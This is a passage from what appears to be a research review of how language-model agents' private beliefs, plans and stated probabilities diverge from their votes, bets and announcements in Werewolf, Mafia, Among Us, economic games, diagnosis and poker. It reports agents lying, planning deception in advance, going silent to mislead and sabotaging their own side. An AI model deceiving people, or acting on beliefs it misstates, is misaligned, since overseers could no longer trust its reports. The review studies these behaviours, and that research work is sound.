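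Nobody appears to have fully tested whether the gap changes with role and payoff. MafiaScope comes closest to giving a match rate by role, but its Mafia agents' rankings may not have been sincere suspicions. Gao and colleagues report separate match rates for the two sides, but those rates are based on a program's beliefs. No published study appears to give separate match rates for Seers, Doctors and ordinary Villagers, who share a side but have different reasons to keep quiet.

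Several researchers have varied an agent's role or payoff while recording something else in private, such as a label, plan or piece of reasoning.

### Self-labelled deception by role

In WOLF, the Werewolf benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues, each speaker privately labels its own statement as deceptive or honest. If deception followed incentives, wolves should use the deceptive label far more often than villagers. The counts by role show almost no difference:

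| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Share | Average suspicion from listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71.3% | 47.9% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 73.8% | 55.1% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69.2% | 60.8% |

Wolves are 4.3 points above villagers. Treating the statements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to +17 points, but the true interval is wider because statements from one game influence one another.

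The rates are similar partly because the label is too broad. It includes omission, so a Seer who hides its findings to stay alive or a Doctor who keeps its role secret would get the same label as a wolf who hides its role, even though the Seer and Doctor are on the village's side. Agarwal and colleagues report that Villagers in particular admitted to hedging and cautious omissions.

The question may also lead agents to report deception, because they answer it after every statement and choose from four kinds of deception and one kind of honesty, in a game they know is about lying. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking agents to evaluate themselves may shape their behaviour. Speakers also gave a reason for each label, and using those reasons to separate hiding something to protect the village from hiding it to protect a partner would test incentives better than the label alone.

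The listeners' ratings don't help validate the labels. When listeners flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive about 72% of the time. But speakers labelled about 72% of all statements deceptive, so listeners would have done as well by flagging at random. The Doctor drew the most suspicion of any role, and the Seer drew more than the wolves.

A more basic problem with these figures is that the paper's totals disagree. The abstract gives 7,320 statements and has wolves being deceptive in 31% of their turns. The main text gives 324 statements, 69.4% of them deceptive, and its counts by role put the wolves at 76%. Those counts add up to 235 deceptive statements out of 324, or 72.5%, whereas 69.4% would be 225. An average of 32.4 statements in each of 100 games would give 3,240 statements, ten times the main text's total. A breakdown by type of deception covers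 710 statements, 40% of them deceptive. The paper also doesn't name the language model that played. The similar rates across roles are therefore weak evidence for any conclusion, including that role makes no difference.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) used the same labelling method in 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. These games have no Seer but add a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out and so wants to look guilty. In all three models, the Jester made deceptive statements at a higher rate than the wolves did, so deception did vary with role.

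Mittal argues that the type of deception depends more on the model than on the role. For instance, DeepSeek's Jesters mostly made things up, while Llama's mostly diverted attention. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception, because its Jesters relied on distortion while its wolves mostly misrepresented their role or intentions. Still, Jesters had the same aim in every model but received different deception labels, so comparing roles across studies that used different models is risky.

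### Plans, promises and actions

A plan written before acting is more useful than a label written afterwards, because the agent can't adjust it to fit what it has already said. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, collected such plans in six well-known games from economics. These games have no hidden roles. Five agents play for ten rounds, and each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately states which action it intends to take and what it will announce.
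2. The agents announce their intentions in turn, each having seen the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its action, which need not match what it announced.

In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one. An agent that announces "cheap" and orders "expensive" has broken its announcement. The researchers call this premeditated if the announcement already differed from the private plan:

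premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the plan ÷ all broken announcements

How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game, even for the same model:

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
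| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

For GPT-5.2, the difference fits the payoffs. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so agents benefit from telling one another the truth. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent benefits if the others believe it will order the cheap dish and order it themselves.

Llama's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma doesn't fit this explanation. It ordered a different dish from the one it announced 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2, but it announced "expensive" and ordered "cheap", while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Groups of Llama agents earned an average of 2.99 per round, compared with 2.00 for groups of GPT-5.2 agents. An individual Llama agent would still have earned more by ordering the expensive dish, so the mismatch didn't serve its own payoff. A high rate of mismatch is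 therefore not enough to show a strategy, either in this game or in Mafia.

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated. This suggests that agents rarely changed their plans at the last moment, but the design favours that result because the prompts for the announcement and the final choice both repeated the agent's plan. A model that has just read "intended action: expensive" may choose the expensive dish partly because those words are in its prompt. MafiaScope avoids this influence by questioning copies of the conversation. Shi and colleagues also caution that the plans are text the model generates and may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

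The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player gives up some of its payoff. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated. Shi and colleagues call the rest impulsive, but they could be sensible reactions to new information. An agent might intend to volunteer, hear two others promise to do so, and decide it no longer needs to. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it was learning to rely on the others. In a Mafia game, a researcher who asked for a plan before the discussion and compared it with the vote afterwards would also find it hard to tell whether a change was impulsive or a sensible reaction to what the agent had heard.

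The gap between what agents say and what they do can also close without any change in what they do. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing "cheap" and ordering "expensive" about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced "expensive". They kept ordering the expensive dish and earned 2.00 in every round, but their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. If a villager's accusations come to match its votes during a game, it is worth checking which of the two changed.

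These results show that the same model can be honest in one game and deceptive in another, but they don't isolate the effect of the payoff. The six games also differ in rules, wording and the number of available actions, and a model may have learned from its training data how people usually play each one. A better test would keep the Diner's Dilemma and change only the price of the expensive dish. If the dish became too expensive to be worth ordering, an agent that was misleading the others for gain should stop misleading them.

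### When agents can stay silent

Every agent in those games had to announce something. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Their GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could send any messages or none. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The researchers varied whether the agents' goals were aligned, competitive or mixed.

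Surprisingly, aligned agents sent the highest share of deceptive messages, at 28.65%, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. Competitive agents had partly stopped talking and were hoarding resources instead, so they had fewer chances to send deceptive messages. The difference between aligned and competitive agents was considerably larger when measured per opportunity to communicate.

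The competitive agents planned their deception more often than the aligned agents did. About 80% of their rounds were premeditated rather than impulsive (a ratio of 4.01 to 1), compared with about 19% for the aligned agents (1 to 4.23). Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. Counting false statements would have made the aligned agents look the most deceptive and missed most of the deception the competitive agents planned.

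This comes closer to changing only the payoff, because the model and setting stayed the same. But it changed the whole group's goals, so a competitive agent also faced competitive neighbours. An agent might go quiet because it wants to mislead the others or because it has learned that nobody shares anything useful. Giving one agent a competitive goal in an otherwise aligned group would separate these explanations.

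Cooperative agents also deceive one another outside this simulation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes cooperative games in which agents hold unequal positions and lie about how far they intend to cooperate. A shared goal therefore does not guarantee that agents' public statements match their private intentions.

The measures used in Mafia have a similar limitation. WOLF applies the label "omission" only to statements, so it misses players who stay silent, as does the match rate for accusations. If wolves tend to mislead by speaking and Seers by keeping quiet, comparing their statements will make the Seers look more open than they are.

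### Giving one player a different aim

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) tests the most direct change of payoff within Werewolf. It kept one player's role and abilities the same and changed only that player's objective, which was to win for its own side, to survive regardless of who won, or to make its own side lose. Everyone else played normally. The study ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

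Night actions are a good place to look for an effect, because no other player sees them. A Doctor who wants only to survive should protect itself more often, and in all four models it did. The figures are the share of protections that the Doctor used on itself:

| Model | Win for own side | Survive | Make own side lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |
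| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% |

A Doctor who wants the village to lose also has a reason to protect itself, since this leaves the wolves free to kill someone else. Votes were secret in these games and shifted markedly when a player tried to make its own side lose. The altered player received about as many votes as before, so the others seem not to have noticed.

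These results strongly suggest that private actions follow payoffs, at least when the prompt states the payoff outright. They don't establish a belief–action gap, because nobody asked the players whom they suspected. A villager that is sabotaging its own side might vote for Ana because it privately thinks Ben is the wolf and wants to protect him. It might also have misread the conversation and think Ana is the wolf, in which case it has failed at sabotage. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing whom it privately suspects. If the new objective works as intended, the match rate should fall well below chance while the villager's private suspicions stay as accurate as a normal villager's.

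Fauchard and colleagues also compared the players' private reasoning with their public speech. They used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The reasoning written before each speech fell into separate clusters for the three objectives, while the speeches overlapped heavily. The one unclear case was the reasoning of a wolf that wanted only to survive, which resembled a normal wolf's because such a wolf also needs its side to win.

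The clusters may be weaker evidence of different strategies than they seem. One player that had been told to survive wrote "My sole objective is survival" in its reasoning, and a normal villager began by restating its aim of protecting the village. If most of the reasoning repeats the instructions like this, an embedding could separate the objectives without capturing any difference in how the players planned. Removing sentences about the objective before computing the embeddings would show how much of the separation remains.

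Players' public speech changed with their objective, although speeches under different objectives overlapped. Averaged over the models, a normal Seer revealed its role in 36% of its speeches, compared with 20% for a Seer trying to survive and 22% for one trying to make the village lose. Fauchard and colleagues counted hand-picked phrases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction is clear. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, also reports that agents with altered objectives adjusted their communication as well as their reasoning and votes. These changes in speech were hard for other players to use; when asked during the debate whether anyone had an unusual objective, players without one answered "no" in more than 90% of cases.

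Fauchard and colleagues found some signs that a wolf's incentives change how it treats its partner. A normal wolf usually defended its partner and tried to steer attention away from both of them. A wolf whose only goal was to survive never defended its partner and mentioned it only when it needed support. A wolf whose goal was for the wolves to lose tried to draw suspicion onto its partner and sometimes revealed its own role. All three kinds of wolf know who the other wolf is, so different beliefs about the partner's role can't explain the differences in what they say about it. This is good evidence that the objective alone can change a public statement, though it comes from reading examples rather than counting every case.

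### A payoff that reverses the right vote

Mittal's Jester role changes the payoff of a vote. In ordinary Werewolf, the wolves benefit when the village votes out any player who isn't a wolf. But if the village votes out the Jester, the Jester wins immediately, so a wolf should be wary of voting for someone who seems to be trying to look guilty. Every role's prompt included a warning about this.

In the main runs, GPT-4.1's wolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, compared with 30% to 40% for Llama-3.3-70B and 20% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Mittal concludes that the wolves were following the group's suspicion without considering whose interests it served. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager in games played by GPT-4.1, the village won all 11 games, compared with 35% of comparable games with the Jester.

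The wolves may not have known they were voting for the Jester. Mittal had another model read the finished transcripts and guess the hidden roles, and it identified the Jester only 25.1% of the time, about the same as choosing at random among the four roles. A wolf that mistakes the Jester for a villager has good reason to vote for it, and its vote then matches its belief. To find out whether the wolves ignored the payoff, one would have to ask each wolf how likely every other player was to be the Jester. A wolf that gave the actual Jester a probability of 0.6 and still voted for it would have acted against both its interests and its stated belief, while a wolf that gave it 0.1 would have misjudged the player's role.

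### Private beliefs in Among Us

Among Us is a social deduction game in which crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while one or more impostors try to kill them without being caught. Players meet to discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed the meetings from 1,100 games. Both crewmates and impostors relied mainly on telling others what to do. Impostors offered slightly more explanations and denials than crewmates, and they preferred vague answers to outright lies. They became more deceptive when others pressured them, but this rarely helped them win.

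The small difference in speech matches what Fauchard and colleagues found in Werewolf and has the same limitation. If an impostor's public statements resemble a crewmate's, the gap between what it knows and what it says must be large, but no one can detect that gap from the words alone.

AmongUs-X, a benchmark from Mirakhor's (2026) master's thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, records agents' private beliefs by prompting them at fixed points in each meeting. It covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. It uses these beliefs to measure detection, deception, influence and how well agents ground their claims in what happened.

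Mirakhor compared these measures with ratings based on wins. A model's crewmate rating correlated strongly with how well it detected impostors (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its impostor rating correlated only weakly with how well it deceived the others (0.22) and moderately with survival (0.47). An impostor can therefore win without changing what anyone believes, for example by not being seen.

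This makes win rates a poorer substitute for private records when measuring the belief–action gap in deceptive roles than in honest ones. The thesis's data could show how often votes match beliefs in each role, since the same meetings produce both. However, the software also checks agents' statements before they make them. With this check, the share of crewmates' statements that were false or unsupported fell from 26.3% to 7.8%, while impostors gave more alibis that fitted the record of the game. Because the check affects the two roles differently, votes would be a safer measure of public action than statements.

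### What a secret ballot would isolate

If agents vote for their top suspects more often in a secret ballot than in an open one, a likely reason is concern about how an open vote looks to the other players. The effect could be larger than the actual level of suspicion justifies, since agents in MafiaScope overestimated how much the others suspected them.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, use Mini-Mafia, a game with one Mafia member, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the Mafia member kills one villager and the detective learns who the Mafia member is. The three survivors discuss twice and then end the game with a secret ballot. The village wins if the group votes out the Mafia member.

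This removes nearly every strategic reason for the remaining villager to vote against its own belief. The Mafia member and the detective will normally vote for each other, so the villager's vote decides who is eliminated. The villager can't waste its vote on a suspect who has no chance of being eliminated, and nobody can hold the vote against it later. To win, the villager should vote for whoever it thinks is more likely to be Mafia.

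In a game that Costa and Vicente print as an example, the villager didn't seem to do that. Diana, the detective, says she has investigated Bob and that he is the Mafia member. Alice, the villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), replies that Bob seems defensive and that she is "leaning toward believing Diana". She then votes against Diana, and the village loses.

Concern for appearances can't explain the vote, because nobody would see it and no further round was coming. Alice may have changed her mind, or her public statement may never have reflected what she thought. The model may also have lost track of which player it meant to vote against. Costa and Vicente did not ask Alice for a private belief, so the example shows a gap between what she said and how she voted, but not what she believed. The mismatch may not be a rare slip, however. As a villager, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly only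 50.6% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin, while Grok 3 Mini did so 85.7% of the time.

This makes Mini-Mafia a useful baseline. If an agent's secret vote in such a game often differs from its private answer, something other than strategy must cause the mismatch, and a similar mismatch rate in a longer game would need no strategic explanation.

Making the ballot open in Mini-Mafia wouldn't test concern for appearances, because there is no later round in which the villager could suffer for its vote. The test needs a longer game. A researcher could save many positions just before a vote, ask each agent privately for its top suspect, and then run the vote with four versions of the prompt. The ballot would be secret or open, and the game would either continue afterwards or end with this vote. The measure would be:

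effect of appearances = (secret match rate − open match rate, if the game continues) − (secret match rate − open match rate, if the game ends)

The second difference is a control for wording. The word "secret" might change a model's behaviour simply because it suggests betrayal, and that should happen whether or not the game continues. Suppose the match rates are 85% in secret and 70% in the open when the game continues, and 86% in secret and 84% in the open when it ends. The effect of appearances is then 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points.

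If the true match rate were 75% in the open vote of a continuing game and 85% in the other three conditions, such a test would need about 450 independent votes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the vote many times from a few saved positions would not be enough, because those votes would share the same evidence.

The order of voting must also be the same in open and secret ballots. Agents often vote one after another in open ballots, but usually all at once in secret ones. In the Mafia games of Kao and colleagues, the prompt for one night vote showed Finley that its partner, Sidney, had already chosen Kennedy, and Finley chose Kennedy too. An agent that sees earlier votes can learn from them or go along with the group, and either can affect its vote separately from fear of suspicion. To prevent this, the program should collect every vote before revealing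 any, and change only whether it then publishes the names.

Comparing existing studies can't replace this test. Fauchard and colleagues used secret votes and Kao and colleagues used open ones, but the two studies also used different models, rules and numbers of players.

A secret ballot would be especially informative for wolves, because voting against a partner to look innocent works only if the others can see the vote. Kao and colleagues' detector, the model that guessed the hidden roles, mistook one vote for this tactic. It decided that River, who was Mafia, had voted for Ronny to distance himself from a doomed partner, but Ronny was an innocent bystander. In another reading, it wrongly named Elliot as River's partner even though Elliot had voted against River. Kao and colleagues say the detector disregarded this discrepancy, and they describe votes by Mafia partners against each other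 as atypical.

If wolves vote against their partners in open ballots but stop when the ballots are secret, they were probably protecting their reputations. If they continue at the same rate, the researcher should first check whether they still know who their partners are.

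## Whether stated probabilities guide choices in simpler tasks

Comparing secret and open ballots could show how much of the gap between belief and vote comes from agents trying to avoid suspicion. But part of the gap may not be specific to Mafia. If an agent often acts against its stated beliefs when it has nobody to deceive, it will probably do so in a game too, and an observer could mistake this for strategy. Economists have been testing people for this kind of inconsistency for more than twenty years, and researchers have recently begun testing language models.

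### How often people follow their own predictions

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 students play 60 rounds of a game in fixed pairs. In each round, both players chose Green or Red and split 8 points. The first player got 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 if they differed, and the second player got the rest. Before choosing, each player wrote down how likely the opponent was to pick each colour, and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy.

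A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given the player's belief. If the first player thinks the opponent will choose Green with probability p, Green is a best response when p is at least 0.4, because 6p + 3(1 − p) is then at least 3p + 5(1 − p). Players chose the best response to their own predictions almost 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The chance-corrected rate is about 0.50.

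Nyarko and Schotter also computed two beliefs from the record of play, one by assuming that the opponent would repeat the last choice and the other by averaging all the opponent's past choices. Players' choices were best responses to these beliefs only about 55% of the time, even though the players' own predictions were no more accurate than the average. In Mafia, too, villagers' votes match their own rankings far more often than they match a program's top suspect, so a low match with a computed belief is not unique to language models.

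People choose the best response to their stated beliefs less often in more complicated games. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists earlier results, including two sets of experiments with three options per player. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found 52% best responses, or 59% when they asked for beliefs before the choice. Rey-Biel (2009) found 69% in games where one player's gain was the other's loss, and 65% in games where the total payoff could vary. Corrected for the one-in-three chance of a best response at random, these rates range from 0.28 to 0.54. The seven-point rise when beliefs came first might mean that stating a belief makes people use it. Nyarko and Schotter found no sign of this in their game, but *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) found that asking for beliefs did change play.

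Wolff and Folli removed the live opponent. Their 55 participants chose one of four labelled boxes and won 7 euros if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. The best response was therefore the box that the participant thought least popular. Only about 68% of choices were best responses to the beliefs that participants reported straight afterwards, and strategy can't explain the rest because nobody could react to the choice.

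Wolff and Folli's proposed explanation is that people hold a range of possible beliefs rather than a single probability, and draw a new value from that range whenever they need one. Someone might give their football team a 60% chance of winning when a colleague offers a bet, then put it at 33% on the way home without having learned anything new. If the belief report and the choice come from separate draws, they can disagree even though both are sincere. In a follow-up experiment, participants reported their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart, and often gave different answers.

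Participants saw between 0 and 360 choices from the earlier experiment, and their best-response rate did not rise with the number they saw. According to the model, evidence that agrees with a person's first impression narrows their range of beliefs, while evidence against it can widen the range. The data showed signs of both effects. In Mafia, a persuasive speech against a villager's current view could likewise make the villager's votes match its reported beliefs less often for a while, even if the villager has nothing to hide.

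### Betting against a stated probability

Language models' bets can contradict their stated probabilities in a way that random sampling doesn't explain. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The models bet on the side their stated beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Noise alone would not push agreement below about 50%. The bets were also fairly stable, since each model mostly chose the same side under two different instructions about how to value money.

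One possible cause is that the models bet on the more likely outcome regardless of price. Suppose a model gives an event a 0.60 probability and the market price implies 0.75. A $100 bet on Yes returns $133 if the event happens, for an expected return of $80. A $100 bet on No returns $400 if it doesn't, for an expected return of $160. The model should bet on No, even though it assigns Yes the higher probability. The villager who should vote for its second suspect faces a similar problem.

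Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could do the task by having them bet on a fair coin at market odds of 25% or 75%. Six of the seven models always chose the better side. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this check can't detect a model that mistakenly bets on the more likely outcome.

The models also learned the market's probability only when they placed the bet. A sensible forecaster might treat that probability as evidence and move its own estimate towards it, which would justify betting less or nothing, but wouldn't normally justify betting on the opposite side.

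The other two experiments found the same result, but more weakly. In one, models answering trivia questions could call a search tool that they were told was reliable. They tended to use it more when their confidence was low, but for some models the relationship was close to zero. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stand by answers they were more confident in, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best.

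If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should decline to answer unless its confidence exceeds 0.90. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering when errors carried large penalties, and lost far more points than they would have if they had acted on their stated confidence. A Mafia agent might be similarly reluctant to abstain, or to admit that it suspects nobody in particular.

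### Two tests that need no assumed payoff

Calling a bet irrational assumes that the model's goal is to maximise its winnings. The prompt may set that goal, but the model may be pursuing another, such as sounding cautious. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests that avoid this assumption. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation for the probability of a condition and in another for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Because the conversations were separate, neither answer could influence the other. They used four diagnostic tasks, each with 200 cases and five repetitions.

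Let θ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, p the probability that the model states, and a the action it takes. The first test asks whether the stated probability contains everything the model used:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Once we know a model's stated probability, its decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of heart disease, 30 of them have it, and the model diagnoses it in 40. If 12 of those 40 are ill, the rate is still 30% and the model passes this test. If 22 of the 40 are ill, compared with 8 of the other 60, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out, because its decisions separated the ill from the healthy better than that probability did.

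A model that acted at random and reported random probabilities would also pass, so Yamin and colleagues added a second test, of whether choices shift consistently as the belief changes. For each action, let d be its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy, and let q(p) be the share of the time that the model takes the action when it states p. Then this total must not fall as p rises:

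sum over all actions of q(p) × d

For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If the model takes these actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it states a low probability, the average d is 0.25. If it takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when it states a higher probability, the average is 0.65, so its choices have moved in the right direction.

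The values of d in this example are invented, but the test doesn't require the real ones. It searches for any set of values that would make the total rise, and the model fails only if none exists. The first test needs no payoffs for a different reason. If the value of each action depends only on whether the patient is ill, the rest of the patient's description can affect the decision only through the agent's belief about the illness, whatever the agent wants. Any remaining randomness in its choices is unrelated to whether the patient is actually ill. Both tests therefore allow for agents that are cautious, erratic or biased towards a default action.

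Yamin and colleagues' one restriction is that payoffs can't depend directly on other details of the case. Without it, they could explain any set of choices by supposing that the model prefers to treat each patient the way it did.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test in its strict form. To see how much information was missing, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The second column of the table gives the average reduction in prediction error from adding the action, so lower is better. The third gives the average margin on the second test, which is positive when choices shift in the right direction at every step:

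| Model | Reduction in error | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

Llama's stated probabilities left out the most, but its average margin was the second highest, mostly because of one task. On another task, Llama was the only model to clearly fail the second test. Of the other 15 combinations of model and task, nine clearly passed that test and six were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction.

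The type of case mattered as much as the model. Averaged over the four models, adding the action reduced the error by 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for childhood fever. DeepSeek's reduction was 22.4% for heart disease and close to zero or negative elsewhere. A model that fully states its beliefs about fevers, or about medical cases in general, may not do so about Mafia players.

Passing both tests also doesn't show that a model is honest. An agent that halved every probability before reporting it would still pass, because halving preserves the information in the probabilities and their order. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent.

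### What it would take to test votes

A researcher can't simply replace diagnoses with votes, because the value of a vote also depends on how the others vote. Suppose a villager gives Ana a 0.5 probability of being Mafia in many positions, but votes for her only when enough others have done so for its vote to count. If the others are good judges, Ana will be Mafia more often in those positions. The villager's vote then adds information about her role beyond the stated 0.5, so the villager fails the first test even though it was sincere and voted sensibly.

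One solution is to compare only positions with the same vote count, tie rule and voting order, so that mainly the belief varies. Secret votes would be the easiest place to start because they can't draw suspicion.

The belief also has more parts, since a villager looking for two Mafia members among six other players has 15 possible pairs to consider. One probability for its top suspect doesn't summarise them. For instance, if the two Mafia members seldom vote against each other, suspecting Ana changes how likely Ben is to be her partner. The second test has a general form for more than two possibilities, but estimating how often an agent votes for each player at each combination of beliefs would require far more than 200 cases.

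### A final vote with nobody else voting

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) avoid many of these problems by asking about a hypothetical vote. They took transcripts of Werewolf games from Kaggle and showed nine models what one non-werewolf player could see. The models had to imagine that it was the last daytime vote and that their only decision was whether to vote to eliminate another player, such as "Jamie". The scenario included no other votes and no later round in which a vote could look suspicious. Wilder also worked on the clinical study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

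Each model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 Werewolf positions, and did the same for kidney disease and for the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that:

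log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of the belief

Here β sets how sharply choices respond to belief. The model is equally likely to act or not when the belief's log-odds equal −α ÷ β. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, this happens at log-odds of −1.39, or a probability of 0.20.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. It ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' stated probabilities alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power available from all their other answers. Weaker models scored much lower on both measures.

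The researchers also checked whether models applied the decision rules they were given. In one prompt, they might tell the model to vote against Jamie if the probability p that Jamie is a werewolf is at least 20%. In another, they might offer a bet that gains 4 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 otherwise, which is worth taking when 4p exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p exceeds 20%. In a third, they might tell the model that missing a werewolf is four times as bad as voting out an innocent player, which also gives a threshold of 20%.

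Smolin and Wilder show detailed results for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the intended threshold in all three versions. The weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, deviated from it more. Models often needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was a bet. They were still more likely to act when their beliefs were stronger, so a model can rank suspects consistently but apply a different standard of proof in each version. In Mafia, a change in the wording of the vote could change whether an agent votes against its top suspect or abstains. A stricter standard for betting could explain why a model declines a bet, but not why it bets on the wrong side.

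These conditions favour consistency. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and 12 of the 13 decision prompts stated a threshold, odds or costs. A villager in a real game gets no such guidance and must choose among several players rather than decide about one. Still, the hypothetical vote would make a good control. A researcher could take a saved position and ask the same model for its private belief, its vote if it alone decided the outcome, and its vote in the actual game. If the first two agree and the third differs, the other players or the rest of the game probably caused the difference.

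The researcher would also have to control for reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that reasons again from scratch may therefore arrive at a different belief, much like the people in the box experiment. Predictions of a model's decisions were generally better when the belief and the decision followed the same reasoning. An agent that reasons separately for a private question and for its vote could therefore show a larger gap than if it answered both after the same reasoning.

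### Where poker players go wrong

An agent's actions can differ from its reasoning because its conclusion doesn't follow from that reasoning or because it doesn't act on its conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, distinguished these cases in Texas Hold'em poker by asking models to write their decision on a separate labelled line before submitting the move.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a different move from the one on that line 0.7% of the time, DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 1.8%. A simple program that instead looked for the conclusion in the models' prose reported mismatch rates of 26.4% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini, but it often picked the wrong action from sentences in which the model weighed several. Inferring an agent's top suspect from its written reasoning risks the same error.

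An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), used a language model to judge whether a player's reasoning implied the move the player made, with a middle score for ambiguous reasoning. A language model should be better at this than a phrase-matching program, and Wang didn't test a language model as a judge, so the larger error rates may not apply to this one.

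The low mismatch rates call for the same caution as the plans that Shi and colleagues repeated in their prompts, because the model gave its labelled decision and its move in the same reply.

Most of the problems arose earlier. In a second experiment, Wang had models state their chance of winning the hand, the pot odds (the share of the final pot that they would have to pay to stay in), a decision rule, and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Claude put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under this rule it should have raised, but it called because it considered the hand marginal.

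Claude broke the rule in this way in 11.3% of its decisions, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek. In 99.5% of these violations, Claude played more cautiously than the rule required. When Wang told Claude to apply the rule mechanically, these violations fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. This suggests that much of the problem was a habit of hedging rather than an inability to compare two numbers.

However, the rule came from the prompt and is crude, ignoring position and how the other players have bet. Claude may have repeated it as instructed and then used its own judgement, which would make some of these decisions justified overrides in Gao and colleagues' sense. The one-sided errors are also weaker evidence if the rule required a raise in most hands, since any other move is more cautious than a raise.

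The distinction is still useful for Mafia. If an agent suspects Ben but writes that it will vote for Ana and then does, the gap arose when it chose a target, and its incentives might explain the choice. If it writes that it will vote for Ben but then votes for Ana, it failed to carry out its decision. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording the agent's suspicion, intended vote and actual vote.

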